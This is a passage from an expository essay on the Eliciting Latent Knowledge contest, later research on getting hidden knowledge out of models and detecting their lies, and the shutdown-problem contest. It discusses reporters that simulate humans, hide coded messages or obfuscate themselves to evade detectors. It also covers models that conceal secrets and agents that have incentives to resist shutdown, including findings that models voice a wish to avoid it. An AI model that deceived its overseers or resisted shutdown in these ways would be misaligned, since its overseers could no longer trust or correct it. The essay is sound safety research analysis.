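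*P*(*A* | *Q*) × *P*(*z* | *Q*, *A*).

The first factor is how likely the answer is before anyone looks at the predictor. The second is how likely the model is to generate the actual state from that answer. By Bayes' theorem, their product is proportional to *P*(*A* | *Q*, *z*), the probability of the answer given the state.

P. expected a penalty on computation to make this model honest. An honest model can go straight from the words "a diamond" to a representation of a diamond. A human simulator has to work out every situation in which a person would say "a diamond", including when a screen is in front of the camera. The answers in the training data are always correct, so this extra work doesn't make the simulator more accurate in training. Both models also have to generate the predictor's entire state, which removes the human simulator's usual advantage of being much smaller than the honest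 model.

P. assumed that ARC had rejected the proposal because a reporter could randomise its answers. Paul Christiano replied that ARC had grouped the proposal with the entries that make the reporter useful to another AI. He thought P.'s name was missing from that category because ARC had been inconsistent about listing people more than once.

ARC objected to that category because the reporter could hide messages in its answers. P. pointed out that hiding messages helps the reporter only if training rewards informative answers. P.'s training instead rewards a model for matching a probability distribution. If the true distribution is *p* and the model's is *q*, the expected loss −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*) is lowest when *q* = *p*, so a model that encoded anything extra would do worse.

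Christiano looked at the document again and said he had misremembered the proposal. He then described a version that rewards the model only when its answers match people's. In that version, the model could represent the scene as a person would imagine it and fill in the rest of the state at random. P. replied that the training scores the model on how well it predicts the whole state, so it would heavily penalise random filling.

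Christiano next assumed that the model would generate the state one piece at a time. P. called this probably the worst choice and pointed out that the first page of the proposal specified a conditional variational autoencoder, a model that generates the whole state at once from the question, the answer and some random numbers. Christiano then realised that he had been looking at "submission #2" throughout the discussion and hadn't noticed that the fifth submission was very similar.

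He agreed that P.'s version was the most promising form of the approach, and that it seemed more promising than the ones that hidden messages could defeat. He also suggested a new counterexample. Suppose the model learns to fill in the state in some order. It starts by treating the human's answer as reliable, so it assigns undetected tampering a very low probability. But sometimes it fills in the tampering before it reaches the diamond. After that, the most likely explanation is that the human was fooled, and the model stops relying on the answer. The answer "a diamond" then fits a state in which the diamond is gone, so the method could give that answer when it is false.

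Christiano thought something like this would work, but he said it wasn't yet a formal description and that he would think about it more. P. objected that the model gains nothing in training by behaving this way, but then withdrew the comment. The exchange ended there.

The first reason ARC gave for its verdict was wrong, but the verdict may have been right. Christiano's new counterexample resembled one in the ELK report, so ARC could have counted it as already published. He also said P.'s proposal was somewhat harder to break than the strategy the older counterexample addressed, so P. may have forced a new assumption and deserved a prize. P. had another award, and the rules promised each entrant only the prize for their best proposal, so the mistake may have cost P. nothing. But it took several long replies to discover that the judge had the wrong document, and an entrant who accepted the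 first explanation would never have found out.

Another reader, interstice, raised a problem that ARC hadn't. The model might learn to generate both the real diamond and its image from the answer, and it isn't clear which of them the answer would match when a hacked camera makes them disagree. P. imagined a single hidden number that produces two noisy measurements, and guessed that the model would recover a weighted average. The algebra supports this. If the measurements imply the values *x*₁ and *x*₂, the best estimate is (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂), with more weight on the more precise one. P. thought this was acceptable, since an AI that wanted the answer to be "yes" would have to protect both the diamond and the image. But ELK requires an honest reporter, and one that blends truth and appearance isn't honest, so the proposal may fail in this way too.

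Other entrants got no reply. One had won $10,000 and believed their proposal survived the counterexamples ARC published for its category. Another, who hadn't won, couldn't see how their entry differed from the winners in the same category. The entry passed messages through a chain of randomly chosen reporters to make hidden codes harder to agree on. The entrant's own counterexample was that the AI might hide codes anyway. That may be why the entry didn't win, but ARC didn't confirm it.

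### Obfuscated reporters

Several entrants proposed detecting a human simulator by looking for the model of human reasoning it must contain. For example, people could train a second model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity, and penalise the reporter if the second model does well. ARC replied that training might produce a human simulator so scrambled that no other model could use it. As an extreme case, it cited indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of hiding how a program works without changing what it does.

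ARC claimed that an obfuscated human simulator could still be simpler and faster than an honest reporter. One commenter thought this was far from obvious, citing estimates that obfuscating a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers would take about 10²⁷ years on an ordinary processor and that running the result once would take 130 million years.

ARC answered that obfuscation multiplies the computation a program needs by some constant *k*. If the human simulator needs *h* and the honest reporter needs *t*, the obfuscated simulator needs less than the reporter whenever *kh* < *t*. In ARC's test cases only *t* grows with the predictor, so this holds for any *k* once the predictor is large enough. The commenter also suspected that the computation might grow exponentially with the size of the program. The proposals would still fail in that case, because 2*ʰ* is also fixed when *h* is.

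The commenter conceded that the counterexample was good enough for a contest about methods with "no conceivable way" to fail, but still expected people to be able to detect a scrambled simulator in practice. The commenter reasoned that training shapes a network's activations so that the rest of the network can use them, and that another network should be able to learn to use them too. ARC agreed that this was probably true, but the proposals also required unscrambling the simulator to be simpler than getting from an honest reporter to a human simulator.

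ARC's verdict here is well supported by its own rules. It is less clear why these entries got only honourable mentions. ARC said it had already listed the counterexample to the randomising reporter, but it didn't say that about this one. Its general warning that models may learn exactly what they are rewarded for in training could perhaps cover it.

### Sensors that nobody has built

One of the four retroactive prize winners disputed ARC's counterexamples to a strategy called "predict hypothetical sensors". In this strategy, people would install randomly chosen sensors and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They could then use the model to predict what many other sensors would have shown, and check those predictions for signs of tampering.

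ARC had two worries about this. First, every description in training comes with a real sensor, so if people ask about a sensor that doesn't exist, the model might treat the description as a false entry and make a strange prediction. Second, tampering might fool any sensor. Tiny machines could take apart the objects in the room and imitate the result of almost any experiment, including the sound of a cracking egg.

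The prizewinner suggested having another AI write instructions for building each sensor, so that the model would predict what happens when people follow them. The prizewinner also argued that a small enough sensor ought to detect the tiny machines before they had eaten it. People could also combine sensors with interventions, such as sending a bystander into the room and filming what happens. Another AI, the "terrifier", would choose the readings most likely to make people reject the plan and explain them in under five pages.

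The prizewinner wanted ARC to give a specific example if it believed that some tampering could escape every small combination of futuristic sensors. ARC's rules instead put the burden of proof on the builder. Its final results still referred people who had added sensors to the same set of counterexamples.

At least one person outside ARC had independently doubted the strategy. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had privately suggested both the strategy and a counterexample to it. He came up with both in about an hour, after spending roughly five hours on the ELK report, although Christiano then helped clarify the proposal. This is the closest the contest came to having a second judge, and it covers only one strategy.

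### Why one failure is enough

Under the worst-case standard, ARC can reject a method by describing one plausible world where it fails. An entrant who claims to have solved ELK has to show that the method works in every plausible world, and nobody has written down which worlds count as plausible.

Under this rule, a judge who is usually right about individual counterexamples could still reject sound methods fairly often. As an invented example, suppose a judge considers ten counterexamples to a sound method and has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one as plausible. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of rejecting the method is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

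However, other people can check a published counterexample. They can look for a contradiction in it or argue that it is impossible, as the commenter did with obfuscation. If ARC finds no counterexample, outsiders learn only that ARC failed to think of one. So ARC's rejections are easier to examine than its approvals, as long as it publishes the right counterexample for each entry.

The prize rules also protected entrants from doubtful counterexamples. ARC's counterexample to compressing the predictor's state needs a compressor that uses a human simulator. ARC wasn't sure that any computer could run such a compressor, since the simplest version has to list every possible world, and it expected that in practice the best compressor would translate honestly in some places. It treated the counterexample as an extra assumption, so entries that proposed this compression still qualified for prizes.

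### The judge's own stake

Christiano had judged arguments about his own work before. In 2018 he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment was doomed. The approach, iterated amplification, starts with a person who uses copies of a weak AI to solve harder problems. A new model learns to imitate the person and the copies working together, and the process repeats with copies of the new model.

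In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano explained that nobody could prove the approach doomed and that he wanted to understand the challenges slightly better. He was most interested in critics who showed that the natural repairs to a problem also failed. He asked for informal arguments rather than proofs and allowed them to rest on strange assumptions. Even so, critics had to address every possible repair, much as ELK entrants later had to address every possible world, so outsiders had the harder case to make in both contests.

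He awarded the full $10,000:

- Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post and discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility is an AI's openness to correction.
- Eric Langlois received $3,000 for an argument that it would be harder than people might think to make the system resist malicious inputs.
- William_S received $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic.

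Christiano had a stake in iterated amplification, but he still paid for criticism of it. He also decided which criticisms were relevant. One commenter argued that it could be safe or could match the best AI systems, but not both. Christiano replied that he was only trying to compete with a particular set of training techniques. The commenter still found it hard to tell what Christiano's problem included, and asked for a precise definition.

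ARC had less reason to reject an ELK entry that worked, because it wanted a solution and had spent about nine months looking for one. It might still have preferred ideas close to its own, or judged those ideas more accurately than others. Nobody has measured either effect in the ELK contest, but economists have studied both among scientists who review grant applications.

### Studies of grant reviewers

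Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were better informed but also more biased about projects in their own area. Overall, their expertise did slightly more good than their bias did harm.

An earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes the method and gives preliminary figures. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She considered a reviewer close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She measured the quality of applications, including rejected ones, by counting citations to related publications that appeared too soon for the grant to have affected them.

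Reviewers may cite better scientists more often, so Li needed to separate closeness to reviewers from quality. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members with similar qualifications.

Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as raising the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But reviewers were also better at recognising good work in their own areas. In the draft, treating close applicants as unrelated to the reviewers would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding close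 reviewers at around 3%.

Li's results suggest that replacing ARC with more distant judges could have made the verdicts slightly worse. But Li studied NIH committees, which have dozens of members who discuss the stronger applications and average their scores. If one member reads the wrong document, another may notice, which was less likely at ARC once Xu was handling all the reviews. NIH reviewers also don't write the problem that applicants are trying to solve. Finally, Li could check the reviewers' choices against later citations, but nobody has a comparable measure of quality for the ELK entries.

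Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that closeness had the opposite effect on scores. They ran an experiment inside a US medical school's grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them. The experimenters measured how far a proposal was from an evaluator's expertise by comparing the standard keywords for the proposal with those for the evaluator's research.

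Evaluators gave lower scores to work closer to their own field. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant evaluators did. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws, and they found no sign that evaluators acted out of self-interest. When they ranked proposals by the scores of the closest experts alone, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150.

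Highly novel proposals also scored lower. The experimenters measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They couldn't assign novelty at random, so they can't rule out that very novel projects really are worse on average.

ARC's judges could see who had sent each entry, as NIH reviewers can, so the favouritism that Li measured could have affected them. But their task was to look for flaws, and months of work on ELK had made them very good at finding them, like the severe experts in the medical school experiment. It is hard to say which effect was larger. That experiment also compared only accomplished medical researchers with one another, on a question about likely impact, while ELK judges had a more definite question to answer.

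The extent of the evaluators' disagreement may be the finding that applies best to ARC's verdicts. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between evaluators explained 19%. ARC's narrower question should have produced more agreement, but nobody can tell how much more without a second set of verdicts.

A second judge would have helped most by judging independently. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored 97 projects and then saw other people's scores. They were more likely to lower their own scores after seeing critical ones than to raise them after seeing favourable ones. A second ELK judge who read ARC's counterexample first might have agreed with ARC without adding much evidence that the verdict was right.

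## Did the ELK problem keep its meaning when others took it up?

ARC judged only the entries that people sent it. Since the contest closed, other groups have published experiments on eliciting latent knowledge and closely related problems without needing ARC's approval. Their experiments show how much of the problem they understood as ARC intended it.

That problem has four main features:

- A method has to work in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center said that the situations in its counterexamples "may or may not come up in practice", but it still wanted a method that had none.
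- The honest model has to cost about as much to train and run as the original.
- The model understands the world through concepts that people lack.
- The model has to answer honestly when people can't check the answer.

The gap in concepts and the uncheckable answers define the ELK problem, while the worst-case standard and the cost limit determine how good a solution has to be. A study can therefore use a weaker standard and still be about ELK, as long as a human simulator and a direct translator would get different scores. If both would score the same, even excellent results can't show which one the researchers have found.

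### Early experiments

Collin Burns and colleagues published an influential method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that treated one statement as true and the other as false. If a candidate direction gives the two statements probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the method minimises

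(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1)² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)².

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to one, and the second discourages assigning both statements a probability of one half. The method doesn't need labels showing which answers are right. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* as evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it.

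But people's beliefs are usually consistent too. If the model also represents what a person would say, that representation gives the two statements opposite values and makes the formula's value just as small. The truth and human opinion mostly agree on questions with well-known answers, so a high score doesn't show which of them the representation matches.

In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models, which give systematically wrong answers in some contexts, and then tried to recover the right answers from the models' internal activity. This is closer to ARC's concern, because the model's output follows an unreliable source while the model still represents the truth internally. But the questions are in ordinary human terms, so there is little or no gap between the model's concepts and people's.

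In the same year, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a benchmark for detecting measurement tampering. Several measurements can all indicate a good outcome, either because the outcome happened or because something interfered with the measurements. A method has to tell these cases apart when given trustworthy labels only for easier examples. A reporter that answers "yes" whenever the measurements look good would fail, so the benchmark preserves the main difficulty of the vault. But it measures average performance on tasks its designers understand.

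The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raised a concern during the contest that applies to all of these experiments. Some entrants wanted to train reporters in realistic simulations where people know the truth, and ARC replied that a reporter might translate honestly there but not in the real world. That is a good reason not to treat a high benchmark score as a solution. A low score is still informative, since a method that fails when researchers can check the answers is unlikely to do better when they can't.

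### Secrets that the testers know

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. The third gives advice suited to a man or a woman but claims not to know the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, reads one exchange and whatever a given technique has extracted, then guesses the secret.

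The most effective techniques supplied the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. When the prompts asked directly for the secret, these techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read the model's internal activity also helped, but less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word, although asking for it in another language improved the results.

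In an earlier draft, the internal tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the model had trained on little else, so its activity was full of traces of that word. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. ELK researchers should also expect that the way testers plant a secret can make it easier to find.

None of these techniques had to translate anything, because the model already has the word "female" for the hidden information. They only had to get past its refusal to say it. ELK's predictor may contain information it has no words for. Cywiński and colleagues don't cite the ELK report and give their problem a different name, so their work isn't really drift. It would become drift if somebody cited the 90% success rate as progress on ELK.

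*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models that already censor certain facts, instead of planting secrets in them. The researchers count a reply as truthful if it mentions more than half of the relevant facts, contradicts none of them, and scores above 50 for honesty. Asking the model to classify its own reply detected lies well. Again, the model and the testers describe the facts in the same language.

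Research on lie detection often defines knowledge by the answers a model gives at other times. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains detectors on four models using *Liars' Bench*, a dataset that counts a reply as a lie only if someone told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. A human simulator gives the same wrong answer every time, so this definition never counts its answer as a lie.

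*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) aims to recover what a model truly believes when its training conflicts with honesty, which sounds much like ARC's goal. In one of its tests, a second model, the observer, has to detect when the first has shifted its answer to any of 1,500 moral dilemmas towards the user's view. Another test has 146 cases in which a model may change its answer under harmful pressure. These tests can expose a model that changes its answers under pressure, but not one whose ordinary answers are already those of a human simulator, because those answers needn't change.

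*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) identifies another obstacle. Developers train a detector on a small set of known deceptions, then use it to select replies for expensive checking. False alarms increased substantially when the detector's training data didn't match the data used to train the model. The researchers concluded that the detector's data must cover the same range of cases as the model's. In ELK this is impossible by assumption, because people can't label the tampering that matters most, and that tampering may not resemble the kind they can label.

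### Papers that start from ELK

Harris and colleagues describe the direct translator and the human simulator correctly. They propose telling a model during training how good its evaluator is. At deployment, people describe to the model a better evaluator than any in the training data and hope that it behaves accordingly.

In one experiment, a model sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and must judge whether the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing with the user, where *s* measures how suggestible the evaluator is. A label in the prompt gives the value of *s*, which ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and is zero at deployment. The model agreed with 47.9% of wrong answers without the labels and 21.6% with them, and its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine training runs, and the labels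 worked in six of them and failed in the other three.

Training already rewards honesty whenever *s* is below 1, so the model only has to continue that pattern. But in ELK, no evaluator in the training data can identify the right answer in the cases that matter.

The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted responses with labels that described the slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. The labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels made up for only part of the drop.

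Some contest entrants had proposed much the same idea. They wanted to label each piece of training data with the number *n* of the evaluator who judged it, in a series *H*(1), *H*(2) and so on, and then ask for a better evaluator. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worried that the model would learn only what kind of data goes with each label, and might behave badly when given a label that could never have appeared in training. The main text of *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* doesn't discuss this objection, although ARC had published it four years earlier.

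The drift is plainer in the work of Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*. They say that Mallen and colleagues introduced ELK in 2023, and also credit them with the consistency method that Burns and colleagues had published the year before. Their definition of latent knowledge is new. A model that gives a wrong answer has latent knowledge of the right answer *a* if some linear function *f* of its internal activity *h* ranks *a* first, so that

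*f*(*h*(*a*)) > *f*(*h*(*b*)) for every other answer *b*.

This definition is very easy to meet. In Park and colleagues' example, a question has four possible answers, and 4,096 numbers describe the model's activity after each one. A linear function can rank any of the four answers first unless the activity for that answer is exactly a weighted average of the activity for the other three. By this definition, a model has latent knowledge of the right answer to almost every question it gets wrong.

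The method also needs the right answer as an input. It compares the model's activity after the right answer with its activity after the wrong ones, selects features that make the right answer more likely, and strengthens them, so nobody could use it on a question whose answer they didn't know. The reported results also need caution, because the abstract doesn't match the main table. The abstract gives an average accuracy of 84.7%, 6.2% above the older consistency method, but the six results in the table average 83.4%, against 74.0% for the older method.

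*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the situation where people can't check the answers. It trains a model on labels that the model generates itself, chosen to be coherent with one another. On three tasks this matched training on correct labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels. One of the tasks was TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which models trained on human text tend to give popular but false answers. Success on it is some evidence that the model isn't simulating ordinary people. It doesn't rule out ARC's human simulator, which reasons like the best-informed people with AI assistance, because those people would know the correct answers.

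*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) presents a proof that methods of this kind optimise a lower bound on "worst-case accuracy". This guarantee differs from ARC's standard, despite the similar wording. The proof treats coherence as a preference for labels with a short description, with length measured by a pretrained language model. ARC's breaker can propose a world in which the human simulator has the shorter description, and a preference for short descriptions would not rule that world out.

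| Work | Worst case | Cost | Gap in concepts | Answers people can't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues | No, success rates on three kinds of model | Low, since the best techniques only start a reply | No | No, the testers chose the secrets |
| Harris and colleagues | No, three of nine runs failed on addition | Low, since each prompt only gains a label | No | No, though the best evaluator is missing from training |
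| Park and colleagues | No, average accuracy | About 3.2 seconds per question | No | No, the method needs the right answer |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* | No, accuracy on benchmarks | Saves the cost of human labels | Possibly, on tasks where models far surpass people | Partly, since only the scoring needs correct labels |

ARC doesn't seem to have ruled publicly on any of these papers.

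### The dispute over the worst case

All four papers in the table relaxed the worst-case standard, as one reader had urged ARC to do when the contest ended. Mark Xu had written under the contest's final results that ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that seemed to show a fundamental reason why the original problem was impossible. The reader called this a mistake that "locks out the most promising directions for solving it". Training data are always consistent with many possible models, so a solution has to assume something about a model's structure, and the reader argued that no such assumption could work for all models.

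A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement had similarly argued that people need some prior belief about how the predictor's internal state relates to the answers they want, but in the worst case they can't interpret that state well enough to form one. They could learn the relation from simple examples, but then they would have to assume that it also holds in complicated ones.

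In the earlier notation, a penalty *R* works in a world *w* if it is lower for the direct translator than for the human simulator, that is, if *R*(*T*) < *R*(*S*). ARC wants this to hold for every *w* in the set *W* of plausible worlds. The objection is that *W* is so large that any *R* will fail somewhere in it. If researchers removed the stranger worlds from *W*, they could use a regularity found in real networks and accept that it might not last.

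Xu thought ARC was making rapid progress. It had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but it hadn't found a core obstruction, and it still had several ideas to pursue. He said that ARC was working on ELK because of core intuitions about why a solution ought to exist. It would probably continue until it found those intuitions to be flawed or had gone a long time without tangible progress. He also repeated ARC's hope that within a year it would either be well on the way to a solution or have a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

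The objection overstates ARC's demand, since a method has to work only in plausible worlds and the builder can argue that a world isn't plausible. But ARC allowed arbitrarily large gaps between the human's model and the predictor's, which leaves a builder little structure to rely on. Xu's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because even if the intuition that a solution exists is right, the solution could be out of reach.

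The later research only weakly supports relaxing the standard. It produced working methods and measurable results, which ARC's contest didn't. But most of these studies also dropped what distinguishes ELK from ordinary lie detection, namely the gap between human and AI concepts and the answers that humans can't check. Redwood's benchmark shows that researchers can drop the worst-case requirement and still run a test that a human simulator would fail.

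### ARC's own changes of focus

The Alignment Research Center changed its approach within the year. In November 2022, Christiano described its work on mechanistic anomaly detection. In ordinary cases, the predicted video shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If researchers had an explanation of how this happens inside the predictor, they could flag any case where the video showed the diamond for some other reason. They wouldn't have to understand the explanation or translate the rest of the predictor's latent knowledge.

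In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston (2025) tests this idea on models like Mallen's. The detectors flagged cases that differed from the training environment. They worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston suggests that they may be good enough for low-stakes uses, which is a much weaker standard than ARC's.

ARC itself worked on the theory of such explanations. It described formalising the presumption of independence as an open problem "currently central to our approach" to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Reasoning this way, called a heuristic argument, gives an estimate that can be revised when a connection is found, and it can be used where a proof would be too hard to find. ELK was still the goal at this stage, and only the approach had changed.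 ARC later described its focus as trying to combine the study of networks' internal mechanisms with formal verification.

By 2025 the goal had changed too. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a "more specific goal", which is to estimate a network's behavior better than one could by running it on random inputs. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million.

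ARC's central conjecture is that every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. In the time it takes to run the network on 1/*ε*² random inputs, the algorithm must achieve a squared error of at most *ε*² times the variance of the network's output. It must also be mechanistic, meaning it deduces the estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but says its opinions about the word are strong enough to guide its research.

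Much of the intended problem remains in this conjecture. It covers every possible network, so it still includes the worst case. ARC limits the computation allowed, and in one version finding the explanation takes about as long as training the network. ARC also expects that the explanations may be as incomprehensible to people as the network. The requirement is weaker in one respect, because the error only has to be small on average over randomly chosen questions. ARC introduced this condition after noticing that an explanation of a single result could simply state the result.

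Getting honest answers to questions people can't check is no longer the immediate target. A model smarter than the catastrophe detector might fool it, much as tampering fools the camera. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges this danger but mostly sets it aside. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* marks mechanistic anomaly detection as "(Optional)" in its list of ingredients the agenda needs. ARC has since launched a White-Box Estimation Challenge to improve its estimates for random networks.

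Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC* lays out his plan to explain how a network behaves in training, predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use those predictions to train it better. An explanation might show, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He also still expects explanations to help define training goals in terms of what causes an observation, which would bring ARC back to ELK's example of the diamond and the camera. ARC has spent little time on that recently because he thinks the main bottleneck is finding explanations at all. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

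He also comments on the wider field, though not on the ELK papers. He calls current alignment research "great work", but gives existing methods a 20–30% chance of breaking down before broadly superhuman AI. This could happen, for example, if people become unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out. He therefore still takes the situation behind ELK seriously, although he thinks it makes sense for many people to keep working on current methods.

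### Which changes a judge can prevent

During the contest, ARC could correct entrants who misunderstood the problem. If an entrant proposed adding more cameras, ARC could refuse a prize and refer them to the relevant counterexample. The entrant might still disagree, but this kept prize money meant for ELK from going to solutions to a different problem.

ARC couldn't decide what counted as ELK research in the wider field. Harris and colleagues and Park and colleagues weren't competing for its money, and they could publish regardless of what ARC thought of their work. Comments from ARC on their papers might have helped readers notice what the experiments left out, but wouldn't have stopped others from counting them as ELK research. Harris and colleagues got the central distinction right by citing the 2021 report, so a clear written statement can preserve some of the meaning without a verdict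 from ARC. But the report didn't lead them to an experiment that tests the distinction.

An author who judges solutions to their own problem can't be relied on to keep their own aims from changing. ARC was free to move from ELK to estimation, and nobody else had the authority to object. But ARC left the original report in place and gave its new goals new names, so other researchers can still tell the two problems apart. If ARC had rewritten ELK to match its new research, its authority as the judge could have helped the new version spread.

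## What happened when an author of the shutdown problem was a judge?

ARC wrote the ELK problem, ran the contest and judged the entries. In late 2022, a separate group called AI Alignment Awards announced two contests on problems that other people had published. One was about goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco was the lead author of the first paper on it. The other was about the shutdown problem, which is how to make sure that powerful AI systems are open to being shut down. Its question came from *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

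Soares and Langosco both joined the panel of judges, but the organisers wrote the rules and decided what kinds of work could win.

### Who decided what

Entrants submitted proposals of up to 500 words, and the organisers often asked promising entrants for something longer. Students and other junior researchers screened the submissions before the senior judges saw them.

In an early version of the rules, both rounds were blind. An entry could earn 25 points for understanding a core problem, 50 for addressing it or otherwise advancing the science, and 25 for explaining the proposal's limitations. It needed 85 points to reach the second round, so even with full marks for understanding and limitations, it needed at least 35 of the 50 points for its main contribution. The organisers said they had posted this version by mistake and replaced it, so the final weights may have been different.

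AI Alignment Awards said it had picked the judges mainly because few other people had thought hard about the two problems. All else equal, it would have preferred precise, quantifiable criteria, but it thought nobody had defined the problems well enough for that. Some commenters objected to the panel's standing and outlook.

Langosco ended up judging only the first round. The second-round judges were Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, so only the shutdown contest had one of its problem's authors as a final-round judge. The results include one judge's comment on each winning entry, but not the scores. We therefore know what Soares thought of two shutdown entries, but not how much his opinion counted relative to the other judges'.

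### The winners

The two contests received 118 submissions and awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, totalling $61,000. The results announcement also reports five honourable mentions of $1,000 each, but lists six recipients, one of them anonymous. Nobody won the advertised maximum of $100,000.

Four of the seven prizes went to shutdown entries:

- Elliott Thornley won $16,000 for theorems about why the problem is hard and a proposed solution.
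- Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for an impossibility result.
- Ethan Perez and three colleagues won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other language models. They found, among other things, that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid shutdown.
- Elliot Nelson won $6,000 for proposing that an agent should expect to learn something from being shut down, because people would correct its beliefs and might then redeploy it.

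Perez was an advisor to the project, so his three colleagues shared the money. As these prizes show, an entry could win by measuring the problem or proving something about it, without solving it.

### Thornley's theorems

Thornley states the shutdown problem as three requirements. An agent must shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause that press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

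Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the case behind one of the theorems. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability *g*. The agent can interfere to lower this probability to *f*, or press the button itself and raise it to *h*. Suppose it values carrying on at *a* and shutting down at *b*. Preventing the press then gains it

(*g* − *f*)(*a* − *b*).

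If *g* is 0.5, *f* is 0.1 and carrying on is worth 10 more than shutting down, the agent gains 4, so it would give up anything worth less than 4 to protect itself. If *b* is larger than *a*, it gains by pressing the button. It has a reason to interfere unless *a* and *b* are exactly equal.

Soares and colleagues had already proved similar theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's theorems need only weaker conditions, such as transitivity (if an agent prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, it also prefers *X* to *Z*). Roughly, the theorems imply that the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown.

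A shutdownable agent therefore has to violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley went through them and chose to give up completeness. When an agent with complete preferences has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley proposed training agents that would still have no preference after such an improvement, so that making a long run more rewarding wouldn't make them prefer it to a short one.

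In his comment for AI Alignment Awards, Soares praised Thornley for breaking the problem into finer assumptions and arguing coherently about which ones people could feasibly weaken. He called the entry "a great start", but wanted it to be much more distilled and to explore in much more depth the consequences of violating the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for expected utility. He didn't say whether he thought the proposed solution would work.

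### Choosing at random when to stop

Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the later version of the proposal, goes some way towards the depth that Soares asked for. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. The agent can prefer one short life to another short life, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one. Thornley defines a lack of preference by behaviour, as choosing between two options at random.

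He compares this to ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. These choices can't be represented by giving each flavour a number. Pistachio would need the same number as each kind of mint, so both kinds of mint would have the same number.

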